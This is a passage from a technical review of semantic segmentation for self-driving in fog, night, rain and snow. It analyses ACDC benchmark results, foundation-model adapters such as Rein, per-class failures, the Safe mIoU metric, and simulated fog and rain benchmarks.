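| Snow | 42.0 | 59.1 | 49.6 | 63.5 | 70.5 |

Every version trained on ACDC beat the Cityscapes version in every condition, including conditions missing from its own training images. At night, the network trained on rain images scored 21 points higher than the one trained on Cityscapes. Training on fog images added 16 points and training on snow images added 13, and none of these three training sets included night images. Training on night images added 34 points, so the other conditions produced between 38% and 61% of that gain.

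Part of the reason must be that all ACDC images share a camera type, a country and a team of annotators. But rainy streets also resemble dark ones, for example in their dim light and reflections on wet asphalt, and training on rainy images may make a network less dependent on crisp daylight detail. If camera and place were the whole explanation, rain, fog and snow should have helped about equally at night, but their benefits differed by up to eight points.

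The network trained at night helps to separate these causes, because dark streets filmed from outside the windshield look very little like daytime snow or rain filmed through it. It still beat the Cityscapes version by 6 points in rain, 8 in snow and 13 in fog. Its training images have little in common with these test images beyond the camera, the roads and the annotation method. The gains are therefore a rough estimate of how much a change of camera and place lowers DeepLabv3+'s scores. The estimate may be low, because the network's training included no daylight images.

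On this reading, differences in camera and location account for perhaps 5 to 15 points of the 2021 drop, and adverse conditions account for most of the rest. This estimate is indirect, and a score on the labelled clear images would be stronger evidence.

Sakaridis and colleagues also conclude from the table that what a network learns from night images generalises better to other conditions than what it learns from those conditions generalises to night. The night-trained network scored 50% to 59% in the other conditions, while the networks trained in those conditions scored only 38% to 46% at night.

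Much of the asymmetry in favour of night training comes from the test images, because night is the hardest test even for a network trained on it. Compared with the specialist for each test condition, the night-trained network scores 18 points lower in rain, while the rain-trained network scores only 13 points lower at night. For night and snow, the gap is 21 points in both directions. Only the comparison with fog still favours night training, where the night-trained network scores 10 points below the fog specialist and the fog-trained network scores 18 points below the night specialist.

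Among the networks in the table tested on a condition they weren't trained on, the night-trained network did worst in fog, rain and snow, and the rain-trained network did best in fog, in snow and at night. A team that could label images from only one adverse condition would have done better with rain than with night, unless its vehicles mainly drove in the dark.

### Rein and the foundation models

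In 2021, Sakaridis and colleagues concluded that labels from adverse conditions were necessary for high accuracy. Vision foundation models have since made that conclusion less certain. However, training all the weights of a backbone such as DINOv2 on the few thousand Cityscapes images can undo some of the benefit of its much broader pre-training.

A method called Rein, published in 2024, keeps the backbone frozen and adds small trainable modules between its layers. Rein-G, the improved version in *Rein++*, works in the same way. The backbone divides the image into patches and describes each patch by a vector of c numbers, its features. Each module holds 100 trainable vectors of the same length, called tokens. If fᵢ contains the patch features after layer i and Tᵢ the tokens for that layer, the module first computes how closely each patch matches each token:

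Sᵢ = softmax(fᵢTᵢᵀ / √c)

Each row of Sᵢ contains one patch's weights for the tokens. The module uses these weights to sum the transformed tokens, adds the patch's own features and passes the result through a small network, which produces a correction Δfᵢ. The next layer of the backbone receives fᵢ + Δfᵢ instead of fᵢ. A patch of asphalt and a patch with a cyclist can receive different corrections because they can match different tokens.

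Softmax weights add up to one, which would make every patch take something from the tokens, even if its features were already good. Rein-G therefore discards the first token after the softmax, so the remaining weights can add up to anything between zero and one. With the Large version of DINOv2, the modules have 2.99 million trainable parameters, about 1% of the 304 million in the backbone.

*Rein++* reports ACDC test scores for Rein-G and HGFormer, an earlier transformer-based generalisation method. Both were trained using only Cityscapes labels. The table lists their scores beside those of the two versions of HRNet from 2021.

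| | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRNet, Cityscapes labels | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 | 35.3 |
| HGFormer, Cityscapes labels | 69.9 | 52.7 | 72.0 | 68.6 | 67.2 |
| Rein-G, Cityscapes labels | 76.4 | 70.6 | 78.2 | 79.5 | 77.6 |
| HRNet, ACDC labels | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 | 75.0 |

Rein-G scored 50 points higher at night than HRNet trained on the same labels. It also beat the HRNet trained on ACDC in all four conditions, by half a point in rain and 5.3 points at night. At least a third of the 15 points that this HRNet was still missing at night could therefore be recovered from the images, even by a network trained without labelled night images.

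Compared with HRNet's 80.4% on Cityscapes, Rein-G scores 9.8 points lower at night, 4.0 in fog, 2.2 in rain and 0.9 in snow. These gaps are about a sixth of HRNet's own loss at night and a tenth or less in the other conditions. They probably understate Rein-G's drop from clear to adverse images, because its own Cityscapes score is probably higher than 80.4%. With the larger DINOv2 backbone, it reached 79.0% there after training only on computer-generated streets.

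HRNet's score is also too low an upper bound for a model as large as Rein-G. The proper oracle would be Rein-G's own backbone trained on ACDC's labels, which might well score higher than Rein-G. Labels from bad weather may therefore still be worth having, though they are no longer necessary for reaching the accuracy that counted as high in 2021.

### Where the improvement comes from

*Rein++* also compares backbones on the ACDC validation images, using training labels from Cityscapes in each case. The frozen version trains only the segmentation head on top of the backbone, while the fully trained version adjusts every weight.

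| Backbone | Frozen | Fully trained | With Rein-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 71.5 | 68.9 | 71.9 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 71.3 | 69.0 | 72.5 |
| Radio-Giant | 64.1 | 70.9 | 72.2 |
| EVA02-Large | 59.1 | 69.4 | 67.9 |
| CLIP-Large | 56.0 | 63.2 | 63.4 |
| InternVL-C (6 billion parameters) | 63.4 | n/a | 68.1 |

With DINOv2-Large, Rein-G adds only 0.4 points to the frozen backbone. Nearly all of the improvement comes from DINOv2's pretraining, before any training on labelled street images. Training all the weights on Cityscapes made the result 2.6 points worse, which fits the suspicion that networks can overfit to Cityscapes. DINOv2-Giant behaves similarly, gaining 1.2 points from Rein-G. The other four backbones score much lower when frozen, and Rein-G adds between 4.7 and 8.8 points.

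A backbone's size explains little of its score, and how it was pre-trained, and on what, seems to matter more. DINOv2-Giant has almost four times as many parameters as DINOv2-Large, yet with Rein-G it scores only 0.6 points higher. InternVL-C is far bigger than either and scores lower than both. It has no fully trained score because full training needed 96 GB of graphics memory even with one image at a time.

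The adverse conditions may not be entirely unseen. All the street labels came from clear days, but the backbones learned from very large image collections, which may well include streets at night or in snow. *Rein++* describes such conditions as underrepresented in the pre-training data, so some examples may be present. HRNet in 2021 had to infer how darkness changes a street from daytime images, while a DINOv2 model may already have seen streets at night. This hardly matters to a car maker as long as the model works, but it makes the ACDC scores a weaker guide to how well the model would handle a condition that is also missing from its pre-training data.

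### Whether night is still the hardest condition

HGFormer and Rein-G score lowest at night, as all the 2021 networks did, but the size of the gap is less certain. On the ACDC test set, Rein-G scores 5.8 points lower at night than in fog. HGFormer scores 15.9 points lower at night than in snow.

*Mamba as a Bridge* (2025), a paper on combining vision and vision-language models, reports much less favourable results for Rein itself. With DINOv2-Large and Cityscapes labels, Rein scores 79.5% in fog, 72.5% in rain and 70.6% in snow, but only 55.9% at night. A related method, SET, reaches 57.3% at night and at least 73.7% in the other three conditions. Night is still about 15 points behind the next-worst condition, about the same gap as for HRNet in 2021.

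The two papers probably used different images. The four Rein scores in *Mamba as a Bridge* average 69.6%, which is close to the 71.1% that *Rein++* gives for Rein on the validation set and well below the 77.6% on the test set. Averaging the four conditions instead of pooling their pixels makes too little difference to explain the gap, since the average for Rein-G on the test set is still 76.2%. The validation set has only 106 night images, so a few badly segmented buses or trucks can move its night mIoU by several points. The test set has 500, so its score deserves more weight. Even so, the 15-point gap between the night scores is larger than most of the improvements that papers in this field report, and a night score is hard to interpret unless the paper names the split.

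HyperAI's aggregator page *Domain Adaptation On Cityscapes To Acdc* lists 77.6% for the original 2024 Rein, the same score *Rein++* gives for Rein-G, so that score may date from the earlier version. The page lists 78.8% for SoMA, another way of fine-tuning foundation models. If this second-hand figure is right, the best overall score has risen by only about a point since Rein.

Night may need different treatment from fog, rain and snow, and a measurement by Leta and colleagues suggests one reason. They compared clear and degraded images to see how similarly the degradation affected the channels, the separate layers of numbers (such as red, green and blue) that make up an image or its features. The correlation between changes in different channels was more than 0.8 in fog, rain and snow, but only about 0.5 at night. A correction that treats a whole channel alike, as theirs does, is therefore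 less suited to night images.

Leta and colleagues report that small, real-time networks without any weather adaptation still lose much of their accuracy in adverse conditions, including on ACDC. Their own models have between 5.2 and 39.5 million parameters and run in real time on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and vehicles. One of them reaches 75.07% on the ACDC test set, level with the HRNet of 2021, but only after training on ACDC's labels. Rein-G scores higher without those labels, but it uses backbones with 300 million parameters or more.

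## Which classes fail, and why

Every network in the 2021 ACDC tests had its lowest mIoU at night but its lowest IoU for the person class in fog. The supplement by Sakaridis and colleagues shows this fog result in all 13 of its comparisons between conditions. These cover the five networks trained only on Cityscapes and the four trained on ACDC's labels, both on one condition at a time and on all conditions together.

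The table shows some of the results for DeepLabv3+. In each cell, the left number is the IoU of the source-only version, and the right number is that of a version trained on labelled images of that condition.

| Class | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 90.0 → 98.2 | 6.6 → 84.2 | 97.2 → 98.6 | 87.0 → 97.6 |
| Building | 61.5 → 88.8 | 50.4 → 85.0 | 82.3 → 93.9 | 71.3 → 90.1 |
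| Vegetation | 76.0 → 87.7 | 42.9 → 76.1 | 88.7 → 94.2 | 77.8 → 92.0 |
| Terrain | 44.1 → 74.6 | 16.1 → 30.3 | 32.8 → 50.8 | 4.1 → 47.0 |
| Road | 82.3 → 93.8 | 73.0 → 94.7 | 74.4 → 92.8 | 73.9 → 91.9 |
| Sidewalk | 57.6 → 77.4 | 20.8 → 75.9 | 29.8 → 77.4 | 32.6 → 70.9 |
| Person | 9.6 → 53.5 | 19.2 → 67.4 | 36.7 → 70.8 | 25.1 → 78.2 |
| Rider | 28.7 → 32.1 | 11.7 → 41.1 | 8.5 → 33.4 | 14.6 → 35.9 |
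| Bicycle | 37.5 → 40.1 | 13.7 → 49.8 | 40.0 → 66.1 | 31.2 → 69.4 |
| Truck | 35.1 → 69.3 | 0.9 → 8.3 | 51.7 → 67.7 | 39.5 → 61.7 |
| mIoU, all 19 classes | 45.7 → 68.7 | 25.0 → 59.2 | 50.0 → 73.5 | 42.0 → 70.5 |

The version trained on night images scores 9.5 points lower at night than the version trained on fog images scores in fog. Trucks and terrain account for 5.5 of those points, but the truck score may be based on only a few vehicles. Roads, people, riders, cars and bicycles all have a higher IoU at night than in fog.

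If the mean covers only people, riders, bicycles and motorcycles, fog is the worst condition, at 43.2%, compared with 48.5% at night, 56.2% in rain and 56.9% in snow. HRNet trained on all conditions also does worse on these four classes in fog (53.9%) than at night (58.6%), while RefineNet does about equally badly in both. A developer who used mIoU over all classes to choose what to improve would work on night scenes and might neglect fog, where the model misses the largest part of each pedestrian.

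A class's IoU doesn't show which classes the model predicted instead. Most explanations for these failures therefore rely on example images and reasoning about how weather affects a scene, without counts of the pixels assigned to each wrong class.

### Sky, buildings and vegetation at night

At night, the five source-only networks scored between 0.1% and 6.6% on sky, though all of them scored at least 80% on it in rain. In Cityscapes, the sky is bright and at the top of the image, but on an unlit street at night it is as black as the walls and trees next to it. Scores for building and vegetation also fell, which is consistent with the networks confusing the three classes.

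Sakaridis and colleagues suggest that classes that are dark or poorly lit at night, including traffic signs, are harder to segment. They didn't test this explanation separately, but their results offer a partial check. ACDC has a second score for which a model must also flag the pixels it considers unreadable, or invalid, and each correctly flagged pixel counts as a success. As a reference, the team replaced the model's flags with the true invalid mask, so every invalid pixel counts as a success and only errors on readable pixels remain.

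With this credit, the night-trained DeepLabv3+'s score rises from 84.2% to 98.5% on sky, from 76.1% to 92.7% on vegetation and from 85.0% to 91.5% on buildings. So roughly nine-tenths of its remaining sky errors and two-thirds of its vegetation errors must be in areas that annotators couldn't identify from the night image alone, which is fairly good evidence that darkness causes them. The credit adds less than three points for people, so most errors on people at night are in areas that an annotator could identify.

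The much larger failure of the source-only networks has a different cause, which is that their Cityscapes training images contained no black sky. Training on 400 labelled night images raised DeepLabv3+ from 6.6% to 84.2% on sky, so a network can learn to recognise most black sky, perhaps partly from its position in the frame.

Leta and colleagues add sensor noise, uneven artificial light and a loss of fine detail as possible causes of their own model's weakness at night, but they didn't vary them one at a time.

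### Road, sidewalk and terrain in snow and rain

Snow covers the kerbs, lane markings and grass that usually separate road, sidewalk and terrain in an image. Terrain is affected most. The source-only networks scored between 0.0% and 4.1% on it in snow, and the snow-trained DeepLabv3+ reached only 47.0%.

Sakaridis and colleagues attribute the low scores for road and sidewalk in snow to the two surfaces looking alike when covered. The pattern extends beyond the network they discuss, as sidewalk scores are lowest in snow in seven of the eight comparisons between networks trained on ACDC. However, crediting the unreadable pixels raises the snow-trained DeepLabv3+ only from 70.9% to 74.0% on sidewalk. In most places where the network goes wrong, an annotator could still identify the surface, perhaps from parked cars or the line of the buildings.

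Confusion between road and sidewalk lowers the sidewalk score far more than the road score because sidewalk covers fewer pixels. Suppose an image has 300 road pixels and 50 sidewalk pixels, and a model labels 30 of the road pixels as sidewalk but gets everything else right. Road IoU is then 270/300, or 90%, while sidewalk IoU is 50/80, or 62.5%.

Source-only networks do about as badly on sidewalks without snow as with it, so snow cover can't be the main reason they fail. HRNet scored 9.3% on sidewalk in snow, 6.7% in rain and 10.1% at night. The different camera and streets may be partly responsible, along with the conditions themselves.

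Sakaridis and colleagues give no cause for the errors in rain. Wet asphalt reflects lamps, buildings and sky, so patches of road can take on the colours of other classes. Drops on the windshield also blur whatever lies behind them, and ACDC's camera was behind the glass in rain. Both are plausible causes, but the class scores can't be used to separate them from each other or from the change of streets. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICM*, write that a network can easily mistake wet sidewalks for road, but they don't test this either. Training on labelled rain images largely removes the problem, whatever its cause. The rain-trained DeepLabv3+ scores 77.4% on sidewalk in rain, the same as the fog-trained version scores in fog.

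### People and bicycles in fog

Fog reduces contrast more the farther away an object is, and a distant pedestrian covers few pixels. Sakaridis and colleagues think this combination probably explains why DeepLabv3+ does worst in fog on people, riders and bicycles.

The other networks support this for people and bicycles. In all eight comparisons between networks trained on ACDC, the IoU for both person and bicycle is lowest in fog. Riders don't fit this pattern, because only DeepLabv3+ has its lowest rider IoU in fog. The other three networks do worse on riders in rain or snow. If fog mainly hid small, distant objects, it should affect riders in the same way.

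People usually remain recognisable in the fog. When unreadable pixels are counted as correct, the fog-trained DeepLabv3+'s score rises from 53.5% to 63.2% on people and from 40.1% to 53.3% on bicycles. Around four-fifths of its errors on people are therefore on pixels that an annotator could read in the foggy image.

Another possible explanation is that the foggy drives passed fewer pedestrians (label shift) or more distant ones. Scoring near and distant people separately would help settle the question, as would adding fog to a clear image without changing anything else.

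### Mixing patches within a class

Li and colleagues designed intra-class mixing (ICM) to reduce confusion between surfaces such as road, sidewalk and sky. These classes have no distinctive shape, so a network relies heavily on texture to recognise them, and bad weather changes the texture. ICM is added to unsupervised domain adaptation and trains a network to give a surface the same class when its appearance changes.

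During training, a slowly updated copy of the network, the teacher, assigns pseudo-labels to an unlabelled image. ICM divides the image into 64 patches and measures how unsure the teacher is about each one. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of the teacher's two most likely classes at a pixel, the patch's confusion score is the average of

1 − (q₁ − q₂)

over the pixels of the class in question. A pixel with 50% for sidewalk and 45% for road contributes 0.95, while a pixel with 95% and 3% contributes 0.08. Within each class, ICM pastes pixels from the half of the patches with low scores over the half with high scores. The network then has to predict the same labels for the altered image as for the original. ICM does this for eight classes: road, sidewalk, building, wall, fence, vegetation, terrain and sky.

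Li and colleagues tested the idea on the ACDC validation images with a simpler adaptation method, running each version three times. Without mixing, the average mIoU was 62.6%. Mixing within classes raised it to 64.5%, while mixing patches between different classes lowered it to 60.5%, even with the labels adjusted to match. Mixing within classes varies the textures seen in training, so the gain is indirect evidence that some of the errors probably came from relying too much on how surfaces looked in Cityscapes. The evidence for guiding the mixing by confusion is weaker, because random mixing reached 63.9% and the difference of 0.6 points is smaller than the variation between runs.

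### Which confusions remain

The table compares four systems on the ACDC test images, with all conditions pooled. HRNet and LiDSeg learned from ACDC's labels, while ICM and WA2Net used labels only from Cityscapes. WA2Net was the best earlier adaptation method in Li and colleagues' comparison.

| | HRNet (2021) | WA2Net (2025) | ICM (2026) | LiDSeg (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 96.1 | 95.6 | 77.4 | 96.6 |
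| Road | 95.3 | 94.5 | 90.2 | 94.9 |
| Sidewalk | 79.9 | 77.1 | 83.5 | 80.5 |
| Fence | 57.4 | 47.6 | 54.3 | 56.1 |
| Person | 75.5 | 72.8 | 77.2 | 75.2 |
| Rider | 54.0 | 50.2 | 60.4 | 55.0 |
| Motorcycle | 58.4 | 57.5 | 62.0 | 50.6 |
| Bicycle | 65.1 | 62.6 | 67.2 | 62.7 |
| mIoU | 75.0 | 73.8 | 75.7 | 75.1 |

ICM has the highest mIoU of the four and by far the lowest score for sky, below even the 80.9% that DeepLabv3+ reached in 2021 without adaptation. ICM scores 18 points lower than WA2Net on sky, but this lowers its mIoU by only about one point, and it makes up the difference on other classes, including a ten-point lead on riders.

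The mixing probably didn't cause the problem with sky. Li and colleagues report that the same network without ICM confused sky with road in fog and snow, and that ICM brought some of its largest gains on those two classes. The network's backbone is DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, so such errors can occur even with a strong foundation model. The backbone also explains part of ICM's lead over older methods. The mixing adds 1.3 to 2.0 points to an otherwise identical network.

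Li and colleagues saw weaker results from ICM on both ACDC's night images and Dark Zurich. They suspect that it helps less on very dark nights, when sky and vegetation are hard to tell apart. A likely reason is that ICM depends on the teacher's pseudo-labels. If the teacher mislabels a patch of black sky as vegetation, ICM pastes real vegetation over it and trains the network to keep the wrong label.

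Sidewalk segmentation has improved greatly since the source-only networks of 2021, none of which scored above 33% over all conditions. But fence, rider and motorcycle are among the four lowest-scoring classes for every system in the table. Li and colleagues name pedestrian and rider, and motorcycle and bicycle, as pairs that adaptation methods commonly confuse. Labelling a cyclist as a pedestrian lowers the IoU for rider as much as labelling the cyclist as road, even though the car still detects a person in the first case.

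### Safe mIoU

*IDD-AW* (Shaik, Malreddy and colleagues, 2023) proposed a score that distinguishes between such errors. Its dataset of Indian roads in bad weather has 30 classes in a four-level tree. The top level has seven groups, such as vehicles and living things, which divide into narrower ones. The distance between two classes is half the length of the path between them in the tree, so truck and bus are 1 apart, and sidewalk and motorcycle are 3 apart.

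Safe mIoU subtracts a penalty from the IoU of each class c:

Safe IoU(c) = IoU(c) − Σ [d(c, s) / n] × |true c ∩ predicted s| / |true c ∪ predicted c|

Here d(c, s) is the distance between the true class c and the wrongly predicted class s, and n is the number of levels in the tree. The fraction on the right is the number of pixels of class c that the model labelled as s, divided by the same union as in the ordinary IoU. If c is an important class, the sum includes every wrong prediction. Otherwise, it includes only pixels that the model assigned to an important class. Safe mIoU is the mean over all classes and can range from −100% to 100%. By default, every class is important except sky and far objects such as buildings.

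Model A, from the earlier example, labelled 20 of the 50 person pixels as road and had an IoU of 30/60, or 50%, for person. If the distance between person and road is 3, the penalty is 3/4 × 20/60, or 25 points, and the Safe IoU is 25%. If the model had labelled those 20 pixels as rider, at a distance of 1, the penalty would be 1/4 × 20/60, or 8.3 points, and the Safe IoU would be 41.7%, while the ordinary IoU would still be 50%.

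Shaik and colleagues trained a network called InternImage on each IDD-AW condition and tested it on the same condition:

| | mIoU | Safe mIoU, only traffic participants important | Safe mIoU, default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 64 | 58 | 48 |
| Fog | 64 | 58 | 47 |
| Low light | 62 | 58 | 48 |
| Snow | 53 | 43 | 28 |

Snow has the lowest mIoU, and the default penalty lowers it by another 25 points. Individual classes can fall much further. InternImage's IoU for bicycle in snow is 0% and its Safe IoU is −99%, so the network missed the bicycles completely and assigned nearly all their pixels to classes about as far from bicycle as the tree allows.

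On IDD-AW, the IoU for people in rain is 48% and the Safe IoU is 15%. Missed pixels can't make up more than 52% of the union, so the 33-point penalty means that the average distance between their true and predicted classes was at least 63% of the maximum. The network must often have mistaken people for something quite unlike a person, not just for riders. Rain was the worst condition for people on this dataset, with fog second worst at an IoU of 62%, so ACDC's result that fog is worst for people doesn't hold for every dataset.

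A later contest ranked entries by Safe mIoU. Shaik, Nagar and colleagues (2024) report in *ICPR 2024 Competition on Safe Segmentation of Drive Scenes in Unstructured Traffic* that the team with the highest mIoU (68.5%) came second because its Safe mIoU was 63.5%, while the winner had an mIoU of 68.3% and a Safe mIoU of 64.7%. The two scores ranked the eight systems in the final table, including two baselines, in nearly the same order, with only neighbours swapping places.

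The contest also doesn't show that training for Safe mIoU makes a model safer. The winning team trained with a combination of two standard losses, neither of which uses the distances in the tree, and the third-placed team did not train on Safe mIoU either. The top three teams all still had negative scores for bicycles.

The original paper gives the InternImage baseline 51% under the default penalty and 60% when only traffic participants are important, but the competition paper swaps the two labels. Under the formula, a longer list of important classes can only lower the score, so the original order must be right if both papers define the scores the same way. The winning team leads in both columns, so the mix-up wouldn't change who won.

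### Objections to weighting errors by danger

The tree in Safe mIoU groups classes by type of object, which is only loosely related to danger. The distances in the tree are also uncertain, since person and rider are 1 apart in the text of the IDD-AW paper but 2 apart in a figure caption. In the example above, this discrepancy would change the Safe IoU from 41.7% to 33.3% for the same prediction.

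Safe mIoU also keeps the equal class weights that make mIoU a poor measure of safety. It penalises some confusions more than others, but then takes an unweighted average over 30 classes. The default list of important classes includes billboards and guard rails, so mistaking a billboard for something very different can lower the score as much as making the same kind of mistake with a pedestrian. Restricting the list to traffic participants helps, but a billboard's ordinary IoU still counts as much as a person's.

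The score doesn't depend on an object's position either, so a pedestrian in the car's lane counts the same as one of equal size behind a fence. The penalty for a false alarm depends on the size of the true class. When Model A labels 10 road pixels as person, the road class loses less than one point because there is so much road. A false alarm probably should count for less than a missed pedestrian, but here the difference comes from pixel counts, not from an estimate of what happens when a car brakes hard for no reason on a motorway.

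Choosing better weights would require evidence of how segmentation errors affect braking and steering. Neither paper compares Safe mIoU with how a vehicle behaves, and no such evidence supports equal weights either. Until someone collects it, a full table of the classes a model confuses with each other would be more useful than either average, because developers could apply weights suited to their vehicle and the roads it will use.

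## Controlled experiments with simulated and paired weather

The networks tested on ACDC segmented people worst in fog, but the foggy drives may have passed fewer pedestrians, or more distant ones. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by adding artificial fog, of whatever thickness they choose, to a clear photograph. The street, camera, traffic and labels stay the same, so any fall in the score comes from the fog. Real fog may have a different effect. A few datasets offer similar control with real weather by pairing photographs of an unchanged scene in clear and adverse conditions.

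### The fog equation

In *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017), Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool added fog to Cityscapes images using the standard optical model of daytime fog. Under this model, fog weakens the light travelling from an object to the camera and scatters daylight into the camera's line of sight.

If each metre of fog removes a small fraction β of the light passing through it, the share that survives a distance of d metres is

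t = exp(−βd)

The scattered daylight comes from the whole path. A thin slice of fog, ds metres deep and s metres from the camera, contributes βL ds, where L is the brightness of fog too thick to see through. A share exp(−βs) of that contribution reaches the camera. Adding up the slices between the camera and the object gives L(1 − t). If R is the object's brightness in clear air, the camera therefore records

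I = Rt + L(1 − t)

Visibility is the distance at which t falls to 5%, which is about 3/β. With β = 0.02 per metre, visibility is about 150 metres. At 20 metres, 67% of an object's own light reaches the camera (exp(−0.4)), but at 100 metres only 14% does (exp(−2)).

Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat has a brightness of 40 on a scale from 0 to 255, the wall behind her has 120, and the fog has 200. In clear air, coat and wall differ by 80 steps. In this fog they differ by about 54 steps at 20 metres (93 against 146) and about 11 at 100 metres (178 against 189). With distance, both get closer to the brightness of the fog, and the outline that a network needs becomes fainter.

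Foggy Cityscapes comes in five densities, with visibility of about 600, 300, 150, 100 and 50 metres. In the thickest fog (β = 0.06), the pedestrian at 100 metres differs from the wall by a fifth of one brightness step, so an ordinary image file can't record the difference. The simulated image still keeps the label "person" from the clear one, whereas ACDC's annotators would have marked such pixels as invalid. A score in thick simulated fog therefore includes errors that a model could avoid only by guessing.

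The model also assumes that the fog is equally thick everywhere and that the lighting is uniform across the scene. Real fog is often patchy. After dark, street lamps and headlights make the lighting uneven, so the equation is suitable only for daytime.

### Where Foggy Cityscapes gets its distances

The equation needs a distance for every pixel. Software can calculate this from how much each point shifts between the two images from Cityscapes' stereo camera. The resulting depth maps have large holes and severe errors, so Sakaridis and colleagues repaired them before adding fog.

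Their software first discards the depth of any pixel whose colour doesn't match between the two pictures. It then divides the image into about 2,000 small patches of similar colour and treats each patch as a flat surface. If at least 60% of a patch has usable depth, the software fits a plane to those pixels. Otherwise, it uses the plane of a nearby patch with a similar colour. Finally, it smooths the map of t while keeping its edges aligned with those in the photograph.

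The software can assign a grey van the plane fitted to the grey building behind it, which gives the van the building's fog. It also keeps existing depth values unless they lie more than 50 metres from the fitted plane, so some pixels of a car 60 metres away can keep a recorded distance of 100 metres. With β = 0.02, the simulation then lets through 14% of their light instead of 30%, and part of the car looks too faint.

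Lighting caused more problems than depth. Most Cityscapes scenes have a clear sky, and fog added over sharp shadows looks wrong. Sakaridis and colleagues therefore limited the refined version of the dataset to overcast scenes in which the software had taken the fog's brightness from a pixel labelled as sky. Of the 3,475 finely labelled training and validation images, 550 met both criteria, or about 16%.

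### Training on simulated fog and testing on real fog

The team fine-tuned two Cityscapes-trained networks on 498 of these foggy images and tested them on Foggy Driving, its own set of 101 real photographs. About half of the photographs were taken with a phone around Zurich, and the rest came from the web.

| Further training | Dilation10 (mIoU, %) | RefineNet (mIoU, %) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9 | 44.3 |
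| 498 simulated foggy images | 37.8 | 46.3 |
| The same, plus 20,000 with pseudo-labels | n/a | 49.7 |

For the last row, a network labelled 20,000 clear images, and the team used its predictions as labels for the foggy versions. This works because fog doesn't change where objects are in the scene, so the labels still apply.

Both networks had already trained on the clear versions of the 498 images, so the gain from those images can't come from new streets. The 20,000 extra images show new streets in other cities, so some of RefineNet's further 3.4 points may be unrelated to fog.

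The gains also depend on the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the network. Dilation10 reached 37.8% when the rate shrank over time but only 34.4% when it stayed constant, slightly worse than without any fog training. Careful depth repair mattered less, since fog made by filling each hole with the nearest depth value, without smoothing, still gave 36.2%.

Simulated fog helped with cars more than with people. In a separate test with an object detector, average precision in real fog rose from 30.5% to 35.3% for cars but stayed at 10.3% for people. The test covered only 33 images with 236 people, so it could have missed a small improvement. Still, it provides no evidence that simulated fog improves results for people, the class that fog harms most on ACDC.

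Hahner, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data*, later replaced the photographs too. They generated 25,000 foggy street scenes entirely by computer, so they did not need to estimate depth from photographs. They reported better results on real fog than earlier approaches, and a further improvement when they combined their images with the earlier data.

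Inverting the fog equation to remove fog works less well. Dehazing software estimates t and L from a foggy image and solves for R by dividing by t. At 100 metres in the example fog, this multiplies any error in the numerator by about seven. Sakaridis and colleagues tried three dehazing methods on Foggy Driving before segmentation. Without further training, two of them lowered Dilation10's score by five points or more, and the third made almost no difference. The team also asked online workers which of two versions of a scene was more suitable for safe driving, and the workers did not reliably prefer any method's dehazed images to the original foggy ones.

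### Corruption benchmarks

Corruption benchmarks test many kinds of image damage but give up realism to do so. Kamann and Rother (2019), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, applied 19 kinds of damage to the Cityscapes validation images, including blur, sensor noise, JPEG compression and four weather effects. Most were filters that other researchers had designed for testing image classifiers, with five levels of severity. The networks had trained only on clean images. The table gives their mIoU in per cent, averaged over the five levels. Spatter imitates liquid splashed on the lens.

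| Network | Clean | Fog | Spatter | Frost | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ (Xception-71) | 78.6 | 64.1 | 50.4 | 20.2 | 18.8 |
| DeepLabv3+ (MobileNet-V2) | 72.0 | 47.4 | 38.9 | 17.3 | 13.7 |
| GSCNN | 80.9 | 67.9 | 47.3 | 32.6 | 12.4 |
| PSPNet | 78.8 | 34.4 | 42.7 | 16.2 | 8.4 |
| DilatedNet | 68.6 | 34.7 | 32.3 | 19.2 | 12.5 |

PSPNet and the larger DeepLabv3+ score almost the same on clean images but differ by 30 points in simulated fog. Kamann and Rother compare such losses by dividing the points a network loses by the points a reference network loses. The reference here, MobileNet-V2, loses 24.6 points in fog. The larger DeepLabv3+ loses 14.5 points, or 59% as many, and PSPNet loses 44.4, or 180%.

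Among the DeepLabv3+ variants, those with better clean scores usually lost less. The other designs didn't follow this pattern, and neither did HRNet on ACDC.

Because the images stay the same, Kamann and Rother could also swap one part of a network and measure the effect. They replaced one module of DeepLabv3+ with a design that an automated search had optimised for accuracy on clean images. The score rose from 78.6% to 78.8% on clean images, but fell from 18.8% to 14.4% in simulated snow and from 14.9% to 7.3% under one kind of noise. The swap made no difference in fog. This is more direct evidence than ACDC offers that tuning a design for clean images can make it fragile.

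Damage to texture, such as noise, snow and frost, hurt the networks more than blur or changes in brightness and contrast. A realistic simulation of lens blur lowered most networks' scores by only about two points. Kamann and Rother also built a more realistic noise filter that affects dark pixels most, as noise in real cameras does. The larger DeepLabv3+ fell to 50.2% over the filter's first three levels, which suggests that sensor noise alone could considerably worsen segmentation at night.

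Researchers still use such filters as a stand-in for distribution shift in general. For example, *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues, 2026) uses them to test corrections to a model's confidence.

### Rain by the millimetre

*Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (Halder, Lalonde and de Charette, 2019) sets the strength of simulated rain in millimetres per hour. The severity levels of a corruption filter have no physical unit, so level 3 snow and level 3 fog aren't equally bad weather in any measurable sense.

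Most raindrops in view are too far away to fill a pixel. Even in heavy rain of 50 mm per hour, only about 1.2% of them do. The rest act together like a thin fog, and the share of an object's light that gets through is

t = exp(−0.312 r^0.67 d)

where r is the rainfall rate and d the distance in kilometres. At 50 mm per hour, 65% of the light survives 100 metres. At 200 mm per hour, an extreme rate that usually lasts only minutes, 34% survives and visibility is about 280 metres. The haze in such a downpour is roughly as thick as the second-lightest fog in Foggy Cityscapes.

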